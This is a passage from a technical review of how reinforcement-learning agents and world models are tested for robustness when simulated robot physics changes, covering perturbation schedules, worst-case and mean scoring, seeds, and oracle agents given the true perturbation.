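3. compute the forces that the recorded motion would now require;
4. compare the forces at the six hinges with the motors' limits, and look for any force left over on the torso's three rows.

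If the hinge torques are within the limits and no residual force remains, the old gait is still physically possible, so the task is achievable. Failing this check does not mean the task is impossible, because another gait might work. The remaining option is then to train an agent on the perturbed robot, ideally one that is given the true value of the perturbation, and measure how well it runs.

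## When the change comes, what the agent may learn, and how it is scored

A dead motor can seem harmless in one paper and disastrous in another, depending on when the motor fails, whether the agent trained with dead motors beforehand, and which metric the tester reports.

### Sudden change, drift and brief disturbance

Let $\theta_t$ be the hidden parameters at step $t$, such as the wind or the strength of each motor. In a sudden change, $\theta_t$ jumps to a new value at a time the agent cannot predict and stays there. In gradual drift, $\theta_t$ changes a little at every step. In a brief disturbance, such as a bump to the robot, $\theta_t$ changes and then returns to its earlier value within a few steps.

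An agent needs a new gait after a motor dies but not after a bump, yet for the first step or two its only evidence of either is a failed prediction. If it revises its model after every failed prediction, it will learn false dynamics from bumps, but if it waits for more evidence, it will keep using outdated physics after a real failure. Zhang and colleagues therefore run Hopper and their robot arms through 300-step sequences that combine lasting changes with short pulses and single-step impacts. Some sequences also include drift.

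Brito and McNamee test drift on Walker by multiplying the motor commands by slowly varying noise, which imitates gradual wear. Under drift, the agent's estimate of the physics is always slightly out of date, so the agent has to update it faster than the physics changes.

Gospodinov and colleagues also separate inter-episodic change (between episodes) from intra-episodic change (during one). After a change between episodes, the robot starts in its usual resting posture and a recurrent agent starts with an empty memory. Gospodinov and colleagues' adaptive version of Dreamer infers the physics from its last 20 transitions, and it collects the first of these with random actions at the start of the episode. A change during an episode happens while the robot is moving and the agent's memory still reflects the old physics. This is riskiest for a hopper, because its episode ends if it falls.

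### How often the physics changes

Two recent papers time their perturbations very differently. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (Yang, 2026) changes the physics of a walking robot once, permanently. *Ada-Diffuser* (Feng, Ge and colleagues, 2026) plans with a diffusion model, which generates a plausible trajectory from random noise, and exposes the cheetah to a wind that varies either from episode to episode or from step to step.

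| Test | Robot | When the physics changes |
|---|---|---|
| Gospodinov and colleagues | HalfCheetah, Walker | at each new episode, or every 200 steps |
| Zhang and colleagues | HalfCheetah | every 100 steps |
| Brito and McNamee | Walker, Humanoid | on for 10,000 to 15,000 steps, off for as long, repeated |
| Yang | Walker | one permanent switch, followed by 90,000 more frames |
| Feng and colleagues | HalfCheetah | at each new episode, or at every step |

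On HalfCheetah, a step lasts 0.05 seconds, so 100 steps take 5 seconds and 200 take 10. On Hopper, a step lasts 0.008 seconds, so 200 steps would take only 1.6 seconds. The same schedule is therefore much more demanding on Hopper than on HalfCheetah.

The interval between changes also matters relative to the length of the context, the recent transitions from which an agent infers the current dynamics. Zhang and colleagues give each model 64 steps of context and have it predict the next 40. These 104 steps exceed the 100-step interval, so every test window on the two HalfCheetah sets includes at least one scheduled change. If the change falls among the 40 predicted steps, no model can predict it, and even a perfect model of the current physics would make errors.

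Regular timing also carries the risk that an agent with memory could learn the timetable during training, for example if the physics always changes at steps 200, 400 and 600. Zhang and colleagues avoid this in their dead-motor set by starting the 100-step cycle at a random point.

In Brito and McNamee's schedule, each stretch lasts ten or more episodes of the usual 1,000 steps each. Switching the perturbation off is also a sudden change for an agent that has adapted to it. In a simple point-steering task, their adaptive controller at first overcorrected when the perturbation ended.

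When the wind varies at every step, there is no settled period. Feng and colleagues prove, under some assumptions about how the hidden factor affects the motion, that four consecutive observations are enough to identify the factor at a given step, up to a relabelling. One of the four comes from the following step, which an agent acting in real time has not yet seen, so their agent uses its own prediction of that step instead.

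### Three tests that share the name "robustness"

Papers use "robustness" for three quite different experiments. A tester can train the agent on perturbed robots from the start, train it on the nominal robot and then freeze its weights, or train it on the nominal robot and let it keep learning after the change.

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with more than 60 tasks, calls training across the perturbations "in-training" evaluation. Gospodinov and colleagues use this design, and Zhang and colleagues also train their models on sequences that contain changes. A high score shows that one agent can learn to handle the whole range of perturbations, but the return alone is not enough to tell whether the agent works out the current physics or uses a single cautious gait that tolerates them all. The score also does not predict how the agent would handle an unfamiliar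 fault. Gospodinov and colleagues trained even their vanilla Dreamer (the standard agent, with nothing added for the perturbation) on perturbed cheetahs, so its scores are weak evidence of how a Dreamer trained only on a healthy cheetah would perform.

Testers can make this design more demanding by holding some perturbations out of training. In the HalfCheetah set with varying mass, damping and gravity, Zhang and colleagues train on 40 combinations and test on 40 others. Both sets come from the same ranges, so the test mostly measures interpolation. In *DADP*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a policy on recorded runs from many robots with different physics, then run it without further training on both those robots and unseen ones. During training, their method infers a robot's physics from a different episode on the same robot, which retains constants such as gravity and filters out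 momentary detail. This requires physics that stays constant across episodes, so a good score on unseen robots doesn't show how the policy would handle a motor that fails mid-run.

The most direct way to measure brittleness is to train an agent only on the nominal robot and then freeze its weights. Gu and colleagues call this "post-training" evaluation. *RRLS*, the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), similarly defines robustness as maintaining performance without further training, and contrasts it with resilience. An agent with frozen weights can still adjust somewhat through its memory or planning.

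When a frozen agent scores poorly, the tester cannot tell which part failed, because the policy and the value function are as out of date as the world model. A model-free agent under the same test is a useful comparison. If both agents lose about the same share of their nominal return, the tester has little reason to blame the world model. Testing a frozen agent also cannot show whether it would have recovered with a little more practice.

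If an agent keeps learning after the change, researchers can measure how quickly it recovers and how much experience it needs. But the result depends on the whole learning set-up, including how much old data the agent keeps and how many updates it makes per step. Yang controls for this by resuming three versions of DreamerV3 from the same saved agent. At the shift, one version discards nothing, one discards old data and one discards its learned dynamics. In the main comparison, Yang triggers these responses at the known moment of the change, so the scores don't include any delay in detecting it. In a separate run, the detector triggers the response.

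Tests that let the agent keep learning give little evidence about safety in the first seconds after a change, before it has had time to learn. Brito and McNamee partly address this by running a frozen agent through the same on-off cycles as their learning agents. They also repeat the comparison with baselines that trained on the perturbations, so their paper includes all three designs.

### Mean return and worst case

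The most common score is the mean return over randomly drawn perturbations,

$$\bar J(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(\pi,\theta_i), \qquad \theta_i \sim D,$$

where $J(\pi,\theta_i)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ under perturbation $\theta_i$ and $D$ is the tester's choice of distribution. Gospodinov and colleagues run 10 episodes with random changes at every 25th epoch of training. If each episode disables one of six motors at random, a given motor escapes all ten draws with probability $(5/6)^{10}$, or about 16%. A single evaluation can easily miss the one failure that the agent cannot handle.

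Worst-case scoring deals with this by looking for that failure. Its formal basis is the robust Markov decision process, which replaces the single transition function $p$ with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$, containing every version of the physics the tester wants to allow. A policy's robust value is its value under the least favourable member of the set,

$$v_{\mathcal{P}}^{\pi}(s) = \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}} v_p^{\pi}(s),$$

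and the optimal robust policy makes this minimum as high as possible.

The two scores can rank agents in opposite orders, as the following invented returns illustrate. Two frozen agents each run on six cheetahs, and each cheetah has a different dead motor.

| Dead motor (invented returns) | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Back thigh | 4,900 | 3,700 |
| Back shin | 5,100 | 3,900 |
| Back foot | 5,200 | 4,000 |
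| Front thigh | 4,800 | 3,600 |
| Front shin | 5,000 | 3,900 |
| Front foot | 500 | 3,900 |
| **Mean** | **4,250** | **3,833** |
| **Worst case** | **500** | **3,600** |

Agent A has a better mean than agent B, but its worst case is much worse. The mean depends on how often each motor fails. If the front-foot motor accounted for more than about 26% of failures and the other motors failed equally often, agent B would have the better mean too.

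Real agents show the same pattern. On RRLS, an agent trained with domain randomisation (many randomly varied versions of the simulated physics) had the best average scores, while an agent trained against an adversary usually had the best worst-case scores. *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a model-based agent that had a good average return on MuJoCo tasks but an extreme drop in the worst case.

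A worst-case score depends entirely on the most extreme cases in the set. If the set includes one robot that cannot do the task at all, every agent scores similarly poorly and the comparison is useless. Checking that the perturbed task is still achievable therefore matters even more for a worst-case score than for a mean.

A compromise is to average the scores from the worst few cases, which is called conditional value at risk (CVaR). For the worst two motors, agent A would score 2,650 and agent B 3,650. Gu and colleagues list CVaR, worst-case and average performance as possible metrics for Robust Gymnasium, but they mostly report the return in the environment where the agent is deployed.

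### Searching for the worst case

RRLS provides six MuJoCo tasks, including HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker, and varies up to three physical parameters at once, mainly masses and friction. Zouitine and colleagues score an agent by running several episodes at each point of an even grid over the parameter ranges. The worst case is the lowest score on the grid, and the average case is the mean. All of their baselines build on TD3, a model-free learner, so the published scores include none from an agent with a world model.

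A grid with ten values per parameter requires testing 1,000 robots for three parameters and a million for six. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) instead uses CMA-ES, an evolutionary search method, to look for the robot on which the agent performs worst, and keeps grid search as a safe check on small sets. Six runs cover every case in the dead-motor test.

The lowest of many noisy scores also tends to be too low. If the agent runs only a few episodes at each of 1,000 grid points, its score on the apparent worst robot will be low partly because of bad luck. Running new episodes on that robot corrects for this.

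The formal definition also leaves open how often the physics can change. In the static model, an adversary chooses one transition function and keeps it, which corresponds to inter-episodic change. In the dynamic model, the adversary chooses again at every step, after seeing the state and the agent's action. The robust value then follows from a recursion,

$$v_{n+1}(s) = \max_{\pi(s)}\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(s)}\left[r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}\,v_n(s')\right].$$

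The two models agree if the adversary's choice in one state places no limit on its choices elsewhere, a property called rectangularity. Physical parameters violate this condition because a torso has the same mass in every posture. A dynamic adversary could make a hopper heavy at take-off and light in the air, which is impossible for a real body. The dynamic worst case is therefore at least as harsh as the static one and may be physically invalid, even if each mass is realistic on its own. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (2024) uses an intermediate model that limits how far the parameters can move per step, and reports scores under this limit alongside static worst-case and average scores.

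### Return after the change

Averaging over a whole run can hide when the agent failed. Yang averages episode returns within windows counted from the shift: the first 30,000 frames, the next 60,000, and all 90,000 together. The combined score gives the later window twice the weight of the earlier one, so later performance counts more than early recovery. If each episode lasts 1,000 frames, the early window covers about 30 episodes, which is too coarse to show whether the robot fell in the first second. Zhang and colleagues have a category for predictions that start 1 to 4 steps (at most 0.2 seconds) after a change. Claims of fast recovery in the two papers therefore refer to very different timescales.

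Brito and McNamee rescale returns in each on-off cycle using the range between the frozen agent's lowest and highest mean returns in that cycle. This makes cycles with different random perturbations comparable. However, a mild perturbation produces a narrow range, so a small difference in return can count as much as a large difference in a harsh cycle. Wang and colleagues rescale between the returns of a random policy and an expert policy.

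### Prediction error

Prediction error measures the world model separately from the agent's decisions. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, every model receives the same recorded actions and predicts 40 steps in an open-loop rollout. The error at step $h$ is

$$e_h = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\left(\frac{\hat z_{t+h,d}-z_{t+h,d}}{\sigma_d}\right)^2,$$

averaged over test windows, where $D$ is the number of state variables and $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of variable $d$ in the training data. A model that always predicted the average state would score about 1.

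The paper's main score first averages $e_h$ over steps 1 to $n$, then averages the results for $n = 1, 5, 10, 20$ and 40. Step 1 is included in all five averages and step 40 in only one, so step 1 gets 27.5% of the total weight and step 40 gets 0.5%. More than half of the weight is on the first quarter of a second. The paper also reports the error at step 40, which is a better guide for an agent that relies on long rollouts.

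Low prediction error does not guarantee a high return, and a planner can do well with a model that is wrong only about movements it never needs. In the one control task that Zhang and colleagues ran, however, more accurate models tended to produce higher returns.

Brito and McNamee report a "control error" that looks similar but measures the gap between the robot's actual next state and the state that the old model predicts for the original policy's action. Their controller changes the robot's actions to close this gap, so the error can fall without any change to the world model. They also compute the error in a learned latent space, so comparing its size with errors from an agent that learned a different space is not very meaningful. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring errors on physical states.

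### Seeds and shared checkpoints

A random seed determines the initial network weights, the exploration noise and often the perturbations. Two training runs of the same algorithm can produce quite different gaits, which may cope differently with the same fault. If $n$ independently trained agents each run $m$ test episodes, the variance of their average score is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{episode}}^2}{nm}.$$

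Here $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ is the spread between trained agents and $\sigma_{\text{episode}}$ is the spread between one agent's episodes. Extra test episodes shrink only the $\sigma_{\text{episode}}$ term. Gospodinov and colleagues average over 10 seeds with 10 episodes each, which gives 100 episodes but only 10 independent agents. Giving every agent the same list of perturbations removes some of the random variation from a comparison.

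Results from a few seeds are weak evidence. If two methods were equally good, the one a researcher favours would still win on every seed one time in eight with three seeds, and one time in 32 with five, the number Zhang and colleagues use for their simulations.

Yang's three seeds also share one saved agent, trained for 150,000 frames before the shift, and differ only in the randomness that follows. This is a good design for comparing responses, because every version starts with the same weights, data and gait, but it is weaker evidence about DreamerV3 in general. If that agent's gait happened to cope badly with doubled gravity, every run inherited the problem, and the spread across seeds would not reveal it. Yang acknowledges the shared checkpoint, leaves independent seeds to future work, and calls the late-window comparison between discarding data and discarding the dynamics a tie.

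Even ten independent seeds may be too few. On the RRLS humanoid stand-up task, the spread of the best agent's worst-case score was more than three times its lead over ordinary TD3, and Zouitine and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from such results.

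## Oracle agents that are told the perturbation

If an agent earns a return of 3,000 on a cheetah with a dead motor, a tester can't tell from that number alone whether the agent did well. The highest return possible for the damaged robot could be close to 3,000 or about twice that. The healthy cheetah's return doesn't show what the damaged robot can achieve, because the healthy one has an extra working motor. Testers therefore usually compare the agent with an oracle agent, which trains on the same perturbed robots and receives the true values of the perturbation as an extra input.

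### What the oracle receives

Gospodinov and colleagues build their oracle from their adaptive version of Dreamer. The adaptive agent summarises its recent transitions in a vector $l$ of 20 numbers, which it feeds to its world model, actor and critic. In the oracle, a vector $\theta_t$ that fully describes the current perturbation takes the place of $l$:

$$a_t \sim \pi(a_t\mid s_t,\theta_t), \qquad s_{t+1}\sim p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t,\theta_t),$$

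where $s_t$ is Dreamer's internal state. The contents of the vector depend on the test.

| Robot | Perturbation | Extra input to the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Wind | the force on each body part |
| HalfCheetah | Torque offset | the torque added at each joint |
| HalfCheetah | Dead motor | a one-hot vector: six entries, one of which marks the dead motor |
| Hopper | Mass and inertia | the masses and inertias of the body parts |
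| Walker | Ground friction | the contact friction coefficients |

The cheetah has seven body parts, so its wind vector has 21 entries if it lists all three components of each force. The robot's observations have only 17 entries, and seven of the 21 wind entries are sideways forces that cannot move a two-dimensional robot.

The oracle receives the values of the perturbation but not their effects. If its input shows that the hopper's foot is 2.5 times as heavy as usual, it still has to learn from experience how the extra weight affects hopping.

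Testers subtract the vanilla agent's return from the oracle's to estimate how much return the vanilla agent loses by not being told the perturbation. In Gospodinov and colleagues' tests, this loss depended on what changed. When they changed the cheetah's target speed, the vanilla agent failed, while agents given a description of the task adapted. In several tests with changed physics, agents given the description did little better than the vanilla agent.

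The oracle can also show that a perturbed task is achievable. If one agent runs well with a disabled front foot, the robot can run that way. A poor return doesn't show that the task is impossible, because the training may have failed. The tester has to check each perturbation separately, and on Hopper a return is evidence that the robot can still hop only if it is well above the roughly 1,000 an agent gets for standing still.

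### Why the oracle should be an upper bound

Gospodinov and colleagues describe the oracle as an upper bound on performance. To see why, let $\Pi$ be the set of all policies that choose actions from the history of observations and actions, and let $\Pi_\theta$ be the set of all policies that see this history and the current perturbation. A policy in $\Pi_\theta$ can ignore its extra input, so $\Pi_\theta$ contains every policy in $\Pi$, and its best member is at least as good:

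$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi_\theta}\bar J(\pi)\;\ge\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\bar J(\pi).$$

The argument works equally well if the worst-case return replaces the mean return $\bar J$.

How much the extra input can help depends on whether the best action changes with the physics. Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022) analyse this in *Contextualize Me* for policies that see only the current state. For any two versions of the environment, either one policy is optimal for both, or the best actions differ in at least one state. In such a state, a policy without the extra input takes the same action in both versions, so it is wrong in at least one. In their three-state example, an action that leads to a reward of 10 in one version leads to a reward of 1 in another. They conclude that a policy that is optimal in every version is guaranteed to exist only if it sees which version it is in.

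Dreamer has a memory, so it can work out the physics from its own transitions. It should therefore do worse than an ideal oracle mostly because this takes it some steps.

### Where the argument stops

The inequality applies to the best policies in each set, but a tester compares trained ones. An oracle has more to learn because it must find out how its actions work for every value of $\theta$. A vanilla agent that settles on one cautious gait can use all its data to refine that gait.

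The argument also requires one set of policies to contain the other, and real networks don't always meet this condition. Gospodinov and colleagues' oracle could reproduce their vanilla agent by setting every weight on $\theta$ to zero. It can't reproduce the inferring agent as easily, because it lacks that agent's separate encoder for recent transitions. The oracle's recurrent memory could in principle extract the same information, but it may not learn to do so in training.

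A third condition is that training and testing use the same range of perturbations. The best oracle policy in training may do anything outside that range, since its behavior there never affected its training return.

An oracle is also limited when conditions change during an episode, because it knows the current wind but not when the wind will change. *NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit for environments whose physics changes over time, lets the user choose what the agent learns about a change. The agent can receive a flag that a parameter has changed, the size of the change, or an up-to-date copy of the environment for planning, but it is never told about future changes.

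Gospodinov and colleagues' design goes further and treats the current physics as permanent. Each imagined rollout keeps the task description fixed, which they consider reasonable over 15 steps, but the critic's estimate of all later rewards uses the same description. If the oracle trains this way too, its critic learns the value of running in a wind that never changes, even when the wind changes every 200 steps. An agent that knew when the wind would change could shorten its stride just before a headwind and might score higher.

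### Oracles that lost

Trained oracles have sometimes performed worse than agents with less information. In some of Gospodinov and colleagues' tests with changed physics, the agent that had to infer the perturbation beat the oracle. When they combined several physics changes on HalfCheetah and redrew them each episode, the oracle also learned more slowly than the vanilla agent. The second result is more surprising, because the oracle could have matched the vanilla agent by ignoring its extra input.

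Röder, Benad and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*, found something similar with another inferring agent built on DreamerV3. They used two tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, Walker and Ball-in-Cup, where the agent swings a ball on a string into a cup. They varied gravity in both tasks, string length in Ball-in-Cup and motor strength in Walker. Gravity ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 times normal in training and from 0.1 to 2 times normal in testing. Two of their baselines received the true values, one only at the encoder and the other throughout the world model and policy. The scores below are interquartile means (averages of the middle half of the results) for agents given joint-sensor input and tested outside the training range. The vanilla scores were calculated from the percentage gains in the paper.

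| Agent | Ball-in-Cup | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring agent | 0.372 | 0.781 |
| True values at the encoder | 0.227 | 0.702 |
| True values throughout | 0.278 | 0.749 |
| Vanilla DreamerV3 with domain randomisation | about 0.20 | about 0.75 |

On Walker, neither agent given the true values beat the vanilla agent. Inside the training range, all the agents scored within a few hundredths of each other. With camera images as input, an agent given the true values sometimes won, for example by 0.777 to 0.758 on Walker outside the training range.

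Röder and colleagues suggest that agents given the true values overfit to those seen in training. The upper-bound argument does not cover unfamiliar perturbations, so these results do not contradict it. Gospodinov and colleagues' results are harder to explain, because they draw training and test perturbations from the same ranges.

Other comparisons have favoured the agents given the true values. *Dreaming of Many Worlds* (2024), the source of the two baselines, reports that this design did significantly better than domain randomisation both inside and outside the training range. Benjamins and colleagues appended the true values to the observations of model-free agents. On Walker with varying viscosity, the agent with the extra input learned faster and reached a higher return. On a pendulum of varying length, the mean return hardly changed and the agent without the extra input did far better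 on some of the test lengths, so the problem is not specific to world models.

### Explanations and how to separate them

Gospodinov and colleagues offer two explanations for the inferring agent's wins. The learned description may contain useful information beyond the perturbation itself, or the true vector may be badly structured for learning. They don't explain why the oracle learns slowly, beyond suggesting that the task representation may play a part.

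There is some evidence that an agent's network structure affects how well it uses information about a perturbation. In *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies*, Beukman, Jarvis and colleagues (2023) trained model-free agents to balance poles of different lengths. The agents received a description of the pole, padded with irrelevant numbers. When this input was appended to the observation, as is usual, performance dropped sharply as the number of irrelevant values grew. When a second network used the input to set some of the policy's weights, performance held up even with 100 irrelevant values. They found the same pattern on MuJoCo's Ant with a changed mass.

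This gives some reason to suspect the seven sideways wind forces, but the evidence is indirect. Beukman and colleagues set the useless numbers to 1 in training and 0 in testing, so their agents, unlike Gospodinov and colleagues' oracle, also faced unfamiliar inputs. *Contextual Intelligence: The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes more broadly from earlier work that the way an agent receives such information strongly affects how it learns.

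A learned description may also help by containing less information than the true values. When Röder and colleagues changed one of the eight numbers in their agent's learned description, the imagined ball moved as if the string were shorter and gravity stronger. For small swings, a pendulum's frequency depends only on the ratio of gravity to string length. A single number for that ratio may be easier to use than two separate values, and an unfamiliar gravity can still produce a familiar ratio.

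To separate the two explanations, a tester could train a small network to predict the learned description from the true vector alone, then run the inferring agent on the predicted description, which contains no information beyond the perturbation. If the agent still beat the oracle, its advantage would come from the structure of the description. If its return fell to the oracle's level, the learned description probably contained information about more than the perturbation.

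Explaining the oracle's slow learning requires a different control. If the oracle's vector combines the descriptions of wind, torque offsets and a dead motor, it has 33 entries, almost twice as many as the observation. The tester could train another agent with a random vector of the same size, unrelated to the physics, in place of the oracle's. If this agent learned as slowly as the oracle, the extra inputs would be the cause. If it learned as fast as the vanilla agent, the oracle's difficulty would be in learning to use the true values. Longer training would show whether the oracle catches up, in which case the bound on final performance still holds.

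The inferring agent may have won some of these tests by chance, since the differences between agents were small in many of them. It also trains on random samples from its estimate of $l$, and this noise might protect it from overfitting. A tester could check this by adding noise to the oracle's vector.

When the physics changes during an episode, some of the oracle's training data may be partly mislabelled. The inferring agent uses one description for each 50-step training sequence. If the oracle does the same and the physics changes every 200 steps, about a quarter of its sequences contain a change and are labelled with the wrong values for part of their length.

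### When there is little to tell

A small oracle gap does not have to mean that the oracle is weak. Sometimes the perturbation's true value adds little to what the agent can already see. Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, measure this as predictive headroom, the amount by which knowing $\theta$ improves the best possible one-step prediction:

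$$I(\theta;s'\mid s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,\bar p(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\right].$$

Here $\bar p$ is the prediction averaged over the perturbations that are still plausible given the state and action, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another.

In one test, a hidden wind pushes an agent around a small grid. Knowing the wind was worth 0.871 when averaged evenly over the grid and all winds. Under random actions, the headroom was only 0.077, mostly because the agent's position already revealed which way the wind had been blowing. Moving the agent to a random cell every two steps removed this evidence and raised the headroom to 0.723. In another grid, where actions failed with a hidden probability, the headroom was 0.055 because the different versions of the physics behaved almost identically.

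Walker's friction test probably has little headroom for the same reason as the second grid, since extra grip changes nothing for a foot that isn't slipping. An agent with memory has even less to gain from being told the friction, because it can use past transitions as well as the current state.

A tester who found high headroom and a small oracle gap would have more reason to suspect the oracle, although a policy can also do well without precise predictions. MuJoCo's physics is deterministic, so without added noise the measure would count differences far too small to affect control. Smirnov and colleagues tested the measure only with noisy transitions and random actions, and they trained no policies.

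### Other references

An alternative to one oracle for all perturbations is a specialist for each, such as an agent trained only on cheetahs with a dead front-foot motor. It needs no extra input because its physics never changes. Benjamins and colleagues use specialists to estimate what they call the optimality gap,

$$\mathcal{OG}=\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[J(\pi^*_\theta,\theta)-J(\pi,\theta)\right],$$

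where $\pi^*_\theta$ is the best policy for perturbation $\theta$ and the specialist's return stands in for that policy's unknown return. On a pole-balancing task with 64 pole lengths, a single agent that did not know the length completed about 40% fewer episodes than the specialists. Benjamins and colleagues point out that a specialist may itself fall short of the optimum, and that the estimate depends on how many perturbations the tester samples.

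Six specialists are enough for the dead-motor test, but random wind would require a new specialist for every draw. When a perturbation lasts the whole episode, a specialist and an oracle have the same optimal return, and neither can exceed it. A tester who has both should therefore use the higher of their returns for each perturbation as the estimate of that optimum.

Researchers who study agents that learn tasks one after another compare them with a related kind of agent, which trains on all the tasks together and knows which one it is facing. *Task-Agnostic Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this agent's performance a "soft upper bound" and reports that a recurrent agent without task labels matched it.

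Yang's reference agent is told only when the change happens, so it still has to learn the new physics from new data. Comparing another agent with it shows the effect of detecting the change late, but not the effect of having to learn the new physics. Late detection had little effect in the doubled-gravity test, where an agent with its own detector reacted 200 to 1,000 frames late and recovered to the same level.

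In teacher-student training, a teacher policy sees privileged information in simulation, and a student learns to act without it. The teacher's return is a natural reference, but the student cannot copy actions that depend on information it lacks, which is called the imitation gap. In *Privileged Sensing Scaffolds Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Springer and colleagues (2024) avoid this gap by having a policy with extra sensors collect half of the training data, without requiring the deployed policy to imitate that policy. They report that the deployed policy often performs about as well as policies that keep the extra sensors. Their privileged information comes from cameras and touch sensors, so this comparison measures the value of better perception, not of knowing the physics.

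*PrivilegedDreamer* (Byrd, Crandell and colleagues, 2025) uses true parameters such as friction and mass only as training labels, so its agent is not an oracle, despite the name. A recurrent network learns to estimate the parameters from the robot's recent states and actions, and the world model, actor and critic receive the estimates. These came within 5% of the true values after a few steps, and Byrd and colleagues argue that for most of the training, using them works almost as well as supplying the true values. They did not train a Dreamer on the true values to check, so they did not measure the oracle gap.

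The only policy in Byrd and colleagues' paper that receives the true values is a model-free teacher, which they train for the Rapid Motor Adaptation baseline. The teacher's student scored 75 on Walker, while plain DreamerV2 scored 716. They suspect that two million steps were too few for this kind of learner. If so, the teacher would also have been a poor reference.

A planner can also use the true simulator, with the perturbation included, instead of a learned model. This removes the model's errors but not the agent's other weaknesses. *EMPIRIC* (2026), a paper on robot planning, includes a reference of this kind that has the correct mechanisms and parameters but not a perfect state estimate or controller. If TD-MPC2 failed on a damaged cheetah, a tester could replace its dynamics and reward networks with MuJoCo. If the planner still failed, the likely causes would be its short horizon or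 its outdated value function. The test would be slow, because the planner's 9,216 model evaluations per action would become about 46,000 engine steps for every 0.05 seconds the cheetah runs.

### The share of the gap closed

Researchers can express an inferring agent's success as the share of the oracle gap that it closes:

$$\text{share}=\frac{J_{\text{agent}}-J_{\text{vanilla}}}{J_{\text{oracle}}-J_{\text{vanilla}}}.$$

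A share of 0 means that the agent does no better than the vanilla agent, and a share of 1 means that it matches the oracle. The share therefore depends on how well the tester trained the oracle. For example, if the vanilla agent earns 3,000 and the inferring agent earns 4,200, the share is 1,200 divided by the difference between the oracle's score and 3,000.

| Oracle (invented returns) | Return | Share closed |
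|---|---|---|
| Trained well | 5,000 | 60% |
| Stopped early | 4,300 | 92% |
| Stopped earlier still | 4,000 | 120% |
| Worse than the vanilla agent | 2,900 | −1,200% |

The inferring agent is the same in every row. Its share rises from 60% to 92% only because the oracle got worse, which a reader could not tell from the 92% alone. The nonsensical shares are less likely to mislead because they are easy to notice. Röder and colleagues' Ball-in-Cup scores give such shares. Their agent closed roughly 220% of the gap to the better of the two agents given the true values, and roughly 600% of the gap to the other.

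When the gap between the vanilla agent and the oracle is small, the share of it that the inferring agent closes is unstable, even if the oracle is well trained. With returns of 4,800 for the vanilla agent, 4,900 for the inferring agent and 5,000 for the oracle, the share is 50%. If the vanilla agent's average were 50 points higher, the share would be 33%, and if it were 50 points lower, 60%. Returns can easily vary that much between seeds, so all three should appear beside any share. Using the best return that any reference agent achieved at each perturbation, instead of the oracle's return, also makes a badly trained oracle less likely to inflate the share.

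## Agents that meet the perturbations during training

An agent without the oracle's extra input has to infer the current physics from its own movements. If a cheetah repeatedly tries to push off with its front foot and the foot doesn't push, a dead motor soon becomes the most likely explanation. An agent can learn to make such inferences by training on perturbed robots. Its ordinary memory may be enough for this, or it may need a separate module that estimates the perturbation.

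### Hidden state or hidden parameter

The first possibility is to treat the perturbation as part of the environment's state that the sensors miss. The standard formal setting for this is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent's observations give incomplete information about the state. The dynamics of a POMDP never change, so a cheetah whose motor dies has moved to a state in which the motor is dead. Dreamer's recurrent memory is meant to fill in what the sensors miss, so a vanilla Dreamer could learn to keep track of a dead motor. Gospodinov and colleagues accept this in principle, but they argue that a memory with no part reserved for the perturbation may need a lot of data to learn to adapt.

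The second possibility treats the perturbation as a parameter $l$ of the physics, which the agent infers separately. Gospodinov and colleagues formalise this as a hidden-parameter POMDP, or HiP-POMDP:

$$\{\mathcal S,\mathcal A,\mathcal O,\mathcal C,\mathcal L,\;p_s(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t,l),\;p_o(o_t\mid s_t,l),\;r(s_t,a_t,l),\;p_c(C_l\mid l)\}.$$

Here $\mathcal S$, $\mathcal A$ and $\mathcal O$ are the sets of states, actions and observations, $\mathcal L$ is the set of possible values of $l$, and $\mathcal C$ is the set of possible contexts. The next state, the observation and the reward can all depend on $l$, so a new goal counts as a change just as a new wind does. With wind or a dead motor, only $p_s$ changes. The last term, $p_c$, is the probability that a robot with parameter $l$ produces the context $C_l$. The definition does not specify what a context contains, and Gospodinov and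 colleagues use the most recent transitions $(o,a,r,o')$. The agent has to infer the distribution $p(l\mid C_l)$ and learn a policy $\pi(a\mid s,l)$ that maximises the expected discounted return.

The two possibilities are mathematically equivalent, because adding $l$ to the state turns a HiP-POMDP into an ordinary POMDP. In practice, they differ in whether the network has a separate channel for the perturbation.

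The parameter $l$ has no time index, so the definition does not describe when or how the physics changes. The agent handles change by inferring $l$ again at every step. Feng and colleagues instead give the hidden factor its own dynamics, $c_t\sim p(c_t\mid c_{t-1})$, so their model can learn how a wind tends to drift.

### From twenty transitions to an action

Gospodinov and colleagues' inferring agent, HiP-Dreamer, adds a small encoder network to Dreamer. The encoder processes each of the last 20 transitions separately with the same weights, and its input doesn't include the transition's position in the sequence. For transition $n$, it outputs an estimate $x_n$ of $l$ and a variance $\sigma_n^2$ that indicates how unreliable the estimate is. Both are vectors of 20 numbers.

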